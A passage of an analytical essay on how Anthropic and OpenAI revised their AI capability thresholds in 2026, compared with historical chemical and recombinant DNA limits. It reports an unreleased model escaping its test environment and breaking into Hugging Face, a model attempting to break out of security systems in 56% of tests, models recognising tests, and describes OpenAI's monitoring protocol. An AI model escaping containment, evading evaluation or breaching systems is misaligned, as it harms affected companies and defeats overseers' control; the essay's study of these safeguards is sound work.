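| July 2026 | Faster progress counts only if it seems likely to accelerate further | Loosening |

### When tests stop giving an answer

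Anthropic added the AI research threshold because a model that speeds up AI development could lead to other dangerous abilities before the company could test for them. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Splitting a threshold lets a company match its safeguards to the danger, but it can also postpone the strongest safeguards until a model reaches the upper level.

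Once a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. But Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

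METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the evidence in Anthropic's first general risk report, which came out later that month. The models had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job.

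METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. It argued that the survey of sixteen people was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that people answer such surveys inaccurately, as METR had found in earlier research. It also objected that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. These objections do not show that Opus 4.6 had passed the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer measure whether it had, much as a laboratory cannot enforce a limit below the lowest concentration its instruments detect.

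On 24 February Anthropic replaced its policy, and the new version had no threshold for automating entry-level research, so a model that could replace junior researchers no longer reaches a threshold for that reason alone. In place of the duty attached to that threshold, Anthropic promised to cover sabotage in its regular risk reports. A separate threshold now applies once it is plausible that widely used AI systems could carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) notes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, although the threshold it removed was itself an earlier one.

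### The end of the promise to pause

The biggest change in version 3.0 concerned what Anthropic would do if it could not make a model safe enough. Before, the company had promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Now it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

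The current version still promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which is one that crosses the AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
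- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor has weak safeguards, which is probably when a company is under the most pressure to compromise on safety. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it.

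The company gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but those results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

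Anthropic also doubted that it could on its own meet the requirements for more advanced models. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models.

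Finally, a strict rule can give a company an incentive to comply by setting weak requirements. Anthropic had not yet defined most of the safeguards for its higher levels, so it could have kept its promise to pause and defined safeguards that were easy to meet. It wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy and that it preferred to acknowledge the problem openly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document, but when it rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Readers had good reason to think that this central promise would stay even if the details changed.

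Anthropic did not justify dropping the promise by saying that its models had proved less dangerous than it feared. If anything, it had become less able to show that they were safe. Dropping the promise was therefore erosion as well as loosening, although Anthropic may still be right that a lone pause would do little good. The case for acting in February 2026 was weaker than the general argument, because Anthropic was responding to problems it expected if it kept the promise. It had found its existing safeguards manageable, and it wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while careless competitors went ahead, had "not yet arisen".

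In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and to grade itself publicly on a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. The reports must acknowledge significant risks from its models even when other companies' models are just as dangerous. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the current version of the policy requires approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as its executives. These commitments help outsiders see what risks Anthropic is taking, but they do not limit those risks.

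### What counts as twice as fast?

Version 3.0 kept the upper AI research threshold and gave it a working definition. Anthropic would consider it met when a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers soon pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate at which models improve or doubling the productivity of researchers.

The second meaning is easier to satisfy, because doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the results. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, in April 2026. It said on its website that this did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog. If Anthropic had always intended the first meaning, the edit clarified the threshold, but for anyone who had expected it to apply once researchers became twice as productive,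 the edit loosened it.

Anthropic illustrates the definition with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate of progress has doubled when a company achieves an 81-fold gain in one year. A 40-fold gain in a year would be only about 1.7 times the normal rate.

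By July, version 3.4 had two ways of meeting the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due largely to automated research and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

That last condition excludes an important case. Suppose new ideas become harder to find, and progress would fall to half its old speed without AI. If AI keeps progress at the old speed, models are improving twice as fast as they would without it. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because AI might continue to do no more than offset the slowdown. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their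 successors, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but a company in this position would already depend on AI for half its progress, which is a reason to be cautious about who or what is doing the research.

The baseline also changed. Version 3.0 compared progress with progress in 2018–2024. Version 3.4 compares it with both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it observed without such help over at least three generations of models. If progress averaged 1 in 2018–2024 but reached 1.5 during its fastest sustained stretch, a doubling would now mean a rate of 3 instead of 2. The fastest stretch is unlikely to have been slower than the average, so the new baseline probably raised the threshold.

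### Meeting the threshold in a share-offering document

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR had seen a private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was literally true, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

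METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

The measurements could not settle the matter. METR also estimated that by October Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It thought AI's own work on research probably accounted for most of the increase. The range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

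Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra interpreted the public version as showing that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted report.

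Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and US law requires companies doing so to describe their risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of this disclosure. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

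One day earlier, Anthropic had published a report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future. Declaring a threshold met on the basis of a forecast is also more cautious than waiting for test scores to show faster progress, because by then the research behind that progress is already finished.

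Anthropic's current obligations are less clear. It must obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and contains significant redactions. But the policy applies that label to a model Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold, and the company has not publicly named one. METR had already reviewed parts of two reports without any such requirement. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead also covers models it will imminently develop, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too.

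Anthropic also plans projects to improve its security, detailed records of all its important AI development work, and tests of whether its models behave as intended. It had listed these measures under the threshold since February and had launched all the security projects by April, before it met the threshold. In the November filing, the company wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of having met it.

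Anthropic did not raise the threshold again in response. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), still listed version 3.4 as current.

### Biological and chemical weapons

In May 2026 Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for helping to make new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

| | Version 3.0 | Current version |
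|---|---|---|
| How much the model helps | Significantly helps, for example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | Takes the place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Who it helps | Various dangerous groups | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How bad the result could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | As bad as COVID-19, or worse |

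The lower level of harm tightens the threshold, since a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 now counts. The greater amount of help required probably loosens it. A model could significantly help a team of experts, for instance by finding errors in their plans, without being able to replace a leading specialist. Nobody can tell whether the threshold is tighter or looser overall without knowing what particular models can do.

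The new wording does have one practical advantage, a fixed baseline. It compares the model's help with what a team could do using the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind removed this kind of baseline from its research threshold.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's framework has two main levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, the company must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

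- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real systems, and develop working attacks that use them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, met this definition. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

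In later tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also built an attack that could run commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

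On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra Critical, the first model to reach that level. In the same announcement, the company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra. It planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitoring were left to stop the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in on 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI itself decided whether these results were good enough.

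The threshold partly worked. OpenAI did not redefine Critical when a model approached it, acted before it was certain, and carried out expensive work that it might otherwise have postponed. But it decided the model was safe enough to release only 25 days after the first warning, and it made every judgement itself. It was also somewhat unclear who inside OpenAI was responsible for those judgements. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

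The threshold also failed to cover the most serious incident of that summer. While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking abilities, the model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model was not Astra, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical. OpenAI was not monitoring the model either, because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

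OpenAI then tightened its practices beyond what the framework specified. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI requires the system for training and tests that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

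In the same statement, on 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these measures together and to fit more capable models. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's current safeguards but does not replace the framework. It is therefore too early to say whether the revision will tighten or loosen the thresholds.

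### Which delays did a threshold require?

The companies announced several delays between August and November 2026, and their thresholds required only some of them.

| Delay | Main reason | Required by a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-week pause in training its latest models | Hugging Face break-in | No |
| OpenAI: Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might be Critical | Yes |
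| OpenAI: its largest planned training run, until 28 August | New safety and security standards | Unclear |
| OpenAI: Astra's release | Astra might be Critical, and later was | Yes |
| Anthropic: training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Work on security and alignment | Apparently not |

The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI linked the pause to the break-in, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety. The framework required neither step for a model below Critical.

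By contrast, OpenAI told Axios that its framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Strictly, the rule applies to a model that has reached the Critical level. OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached it, but followed the rule as if it had, as Anthropic had done with ASL-3.

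The pause in the largest training run is harder to classify. The run was for future versions of Astra, which would probably be at least as dangerous, so the Critical rule gave OpenAI a reason to wait. But the company also attributed its slower pace to the break-in and to rapid progress in its own research. It restarted the run four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

Anthropic had already declared its AI research threshold met when it delayed training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would put off the training until January and would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only when the company has a clear lead or all its close competitors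 are demonstrably careful, and neither condition seems to have held.

Anthropic's voluntary delay was more than some observers had expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from the company's share-offering document, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A voluntary delay can reduce risk as much as a compulsory one of the same length, but Anthropic can end this one whenever it chooses, without having to show that it has met any particular standard.

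On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of shared thresholds. A shared rule would address the objection that a company that pauses alone only falls behind. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass it.

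## What does the older record predict for AI capability thresholds?

The older record suggests that AI companies will loosen their voluntary thresholds as models approach them, unless an alarming incident comes first. Legal thresholds should be harder to loosen but will tend to fall behind the technology. These predictions depend on who sets and tests a limit, what happens if nobody acts, how visible the harm is, and how much compliance costs.

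### Who sets the threshold, and who tests the model?

Most older limits came from bodies that did not sell the hazardous product, although ACGIH let employees of Dow and DuPont draft the case for limits on their own companies' chemicals. But leading AI developers "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", as OpenAI's Lehane (2026) acknowledges in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The closest precedent is NASA, which certified its own shuttle engines and relaxed the standard as the engines fell short of it.

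AI companies also run most of the tests and judge the results. Food manufacturers tested their additives too, but they had to persuade a regulator. Since research by universities and governments led to many of the cuts in older limits, more outside testing of AI should make tightening more likely. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded outside evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

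Outside testers may have little effect if they cannot impose penalties. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to comparing METR's monitoring of Anthropic with banking supervision, because banks face serious government penalties. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked for mandatory, independent audits.

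The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Toxicologists did not have this problem, because a rat cannot recognise a test and change its result. A company could therefore leave its threshold unchanged and fail to notice that a model had passed it.

### What happens if nobody acts?

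OSHA's limits froze largely because they were hard to change, but an AI company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. Voluntary thresholds should therefore rarely freeze, and the 19 revisions so far support this prediction.

The default also matters when a test result is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stronger safeguards when they could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. The FDA, by contrast, let brominated vegetable oil stay on sale while its safety was uncertain. The companies' default is more protective, but it gives them a reason to redefine a threshold once they can no longer rule out that a model has passed it.

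### How visible is the harm?

OSHA cut its vinyl chloride limit the same year that workers' deaths came to light. AI companies can react even faster. OpenAI, for example, paused some training within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in.

Thresholds for hacking and loss of control may therefore tighten after incidents that do limited damage. Such early warnings are less likely for biological weapons, because the first visible failure could kill a great many people.

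A long run without disaster is weak evidence of safety. If a harm has not occurred in n independent trials, statisticians can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above roughly 3 ÷ n per trial. Mobil's 179 workers without eye damage ruled out a risk above about 1.7% per worker. Thirty releases of leading AI models without a catastrophe would rule out only a risk above about 10% per release. Showing that the risk was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. For AI, the evidence is weaker still, because each new model may be more dangerous than the last.

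### Why AI thresholds become more expensive to keep

Where workplace exposures fell, they typically fell by about 8% a year. At that rate, a factory that could barely meet a limit when ACGIH adopted it would be below half the limit ten years later. ACGIH could then tighten the limit at little cost to that factory.

Chemical firms have most reason to resist a limit before they buy the equipment to meet it, but AI companies have most reason to resist just before a threshold takes effect. A company usually adopts a threshold while its models are well below it, so the promise restricts almost nothing at first. It starts to restrict the company when a model gets close to the threshold, which is also when the model is likely to be most valuable.

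If this is right, companies should loosen their limits mostly around the time a model approaches a threshold. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it activated the safeguards, and dropped its lower AI research threshold two weeks after reporting that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has raised its upper threshold since declaring it met.

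Promises to add safeguards should be easier to keep than promises to stop, so companies are more likely to keep them. Filters and monitoring are like a factory's equipment, because a company can reuse them once it has built them. A delay gets more expensive as models earn more and rivals catch up. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's version 3.0 fits this pattern, but it is not an independent test because it helped to suggest the pattern.

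Direct rivalry adds to the pressure because a voluntary AI threshold binds only the company that adopts it, whereas OSHA's vinyl chloride limit applied to every American producer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He also describes a race to the top, in which other companies take more interest in a safety practice after recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Both may be happening, since companies have weakened most of the commitments they changed but have also added many new ones.

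### Limits that loosen without changing

Some governments set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model, which requires no test of its abilities. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The figure was provisional, to apply until the Commerce Department defined a replacement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration described earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation and did not rely on new evidence that the models were safer, so the revocation counts as erosion.

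The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can change the figure as algorithms improve, and can apply these duties to models below it. This should make the EU threshold harder to abolish than the American one but easier to update than most of OSHA's limits.

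The same amount of computation can train more capable models over time. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of normal progress. After two years, a model trained just under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could match one that would previously have needed almost 9 × 10²⁵. To keep covering the same abilities, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

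As training budgets grew, more models would cross the threshold, including some far less capable than the leading ones. Their developers would have a reason to ask for a higher threshold, even though continuing to supervise models of the same ability would require a lower one.

OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, on the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, its models have improved from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest.

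Perplexity captures some of the efficiency gains that a limit on computation would miss. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered it much better than computation alone for this reason. But perplexity measures initial training, and developers also improve models afterward, for example by training them to reason through hard problems.

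To estimate how much this matters, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. He fitted a line that predicted each model's overall benchmark score from its perplexity before further training and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models:

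6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

A perplexity cap might therefore only slow progress to about half its uncapped speed, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, and developers might put more effort into later training if a cap blocked other improvements. A company might also find ways to make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model less capable.

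Unlike a frozen limit on a chemical, a frozen cap on computation or perplexity permits more danger over time. Benzene is no more toxic today than it was in 1946, so freezing its limit does not increase the permitted danger.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

The rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s are a useful check because scientists, like AI companies, set limits before the feared harm had occurred. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, and some feared accidentally making a harmless bacterium highly infectious.

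In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences panel asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and recommended matching the precautions for each experiment to its supposed risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected research, issued guidelines based on this recommendation in June 1976. The guidelines banned the experiments thought most dangerous and set four levels of containment for the others, from P1, ordinary laboratory precautions, to P4, ultra-secure facilities (described at the time in TIME's *Doomsday*). Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, the similar four-level system that laboratories use today.

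Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the rules clearly needed revising. He admits that the NIH had not included a procedure for changing them. They stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years. The revised guidelines, in effect from January 1979, exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and created a way to make further changes.

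The rules then loosened quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists new versions in January 1980, November 1980 and July 1981. The last version exempted research with K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. As with chemical limits, the revision procedure helped determine when the rules changed.

Good evidence supported the loosening. The molecular biologists who wrote the first rules had not consulted enough experts on infection, who thought K-12 was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. A workshop in June 1977 reviewed old and new evidence about such bacteria. The government scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin also tested a small version of the feared accident by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

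Many people objected. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and another lawsuit tried to block Rowe and Martin's experiment. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the field in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. Other critics doubted that molecular biologists should police themselves. The NIH's advisory committee gained 14 new members at the end of 1978, six of them from outside biology. In 1982, after considering a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary, the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

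AI companies do not have comparable evidence for loosening their thresholds. K-12 was still the same strain in 1981, so a reassuring experiment remained relevant to later work, whereas a company may replace its AI model within months. Rowe and Martin could also test a feared route to harm directly. By contrast, Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological risk gave ambiguous results, and the Hugging Face break-in was a small version of one feared accident.

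Researchers can gather comparable evidence on narrower questions. A trial might show that novices with a particular model are no better at dangerous laboratory work than novices without it. This result could justify lighter safeguards for that model, but researchers would need to repeat the trial for a more capable model.

### The case against using these precedents

A reader could reasonably reject the whole comparison. Unlike benzene, AI systems improve each year, can detect when they are being tested and can help develop their successors. Regulators in the older fields also learned from people already harmed, including radium dial painters and vinyl chloride workers. If the first major AI accident is a catastrophe, there may be no chance to learn from it, and the history of gradual correction would be falsely reassuring.

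The older record can also support several different predictions. With a dozen well-known cases and five conditions to choose from, someone can explain almost any outcome after the event. A critic could cite the quick cut in the vinyl chloride limit to predict that AI incidents will make companies much stricter. The difference in pace also weakens the comparison, since AI companies may go through several generations of models in the time OSHA once took to write a single rule.

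These objections greatly weaken the comparison as a guide to how dangerous AI is, and therefore to whether capability thresholds are strict enough. They matter less for predicting how organisations will change their own thresholds, because a company has a reason to loosen a rule that is expensive, easy to change and not binding on its rivals, whether the hazard is a solvent or an AI model.

### What to watch for

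The table gives predictions specific enough for later events to count against them.

| Kind of threshold | Expected change | Evidence for the prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, requiring safeguards | Companies mostly keep it | The next model to reach it gets similar or better safeguards | A company drops safeguards because a rival has none |
| Voluntary, requiring delay | Loosening as a model approaches | A narrower definition or new exception within months of an unclear test | A company keeps waiting while a rival releases a comparable model |
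| Legal, with a fixed number | Freezing, which lets permitted capability rise | The number stays the same as efficiency improves | A regulator lowers it to keep pace |
| Legal, with regular review | Tightening after incidents, with reversals when governments change | Major revisions follow accidents or elections | Revisions mainly follow test results |
| Shared among companies | A lax start, then loosening when a member gets close | Nobody has to change plans to meet the first limit | A member gives up or delays a planned model |

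OpenAI's promised revision of its Preparedness Framework will be an early test of the first two predictions. The company could keep the safeguards it built for Astra while making it easier to continue developing the next Critical model. A stricter rule on when to stop development would count against the second prediction, although the Hugging Face incident might explain the stricter rule.

Three main bills before Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a Commerce Department centre limit how fast capabilities grow. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to test models.

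MONITOR's default is like the one for new food additives, which a company can't sell without permission. This would give developers a strong reason to supply evidence. But the regulator might issue temporary approvals and keep extending them, as happened with America's provisional food colours. SAFE's main weakness is that most of the act would take 18 months to come into force, though the government could issue emergency orders almost at once. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be about five times as efficient after 18 months (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2).

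Standards under any of these laws could still stop changing if each revision required years of hearings and litigation. A review deadline that outsiders could enforce in court would make this less likely, as it has under the Clean Air Act.

State laws could limit the damage if federal rules weakened. Some states kept OSHA's 1989 limits after a court struck them down. For AI, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and none of the three federal bills would override stronger state rules.

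Companies will also try to influence where a legal limit starts. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated was much weaker than an earlier version of FRONTIER. ACGIH's history suggests that if a legal standard starts near what leading companies already do, regulators could tighten it as safeguards improve, provided the law makes revision easy.

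The shared limits that OpenAI proposes would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Loosening a limit because a new monitoring method works would be like relaxing the recombinant DNA rules for E. coli K-12, but doing so because one member had fallen behind would be erosion. The proposal does not specify who would decide which of these was happening, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

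The other difficulty is who joins a shared limit. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. If Chinese developers did not join, the American members could soon face the same competitive pressure that led Anthropic to loosen its own limit.
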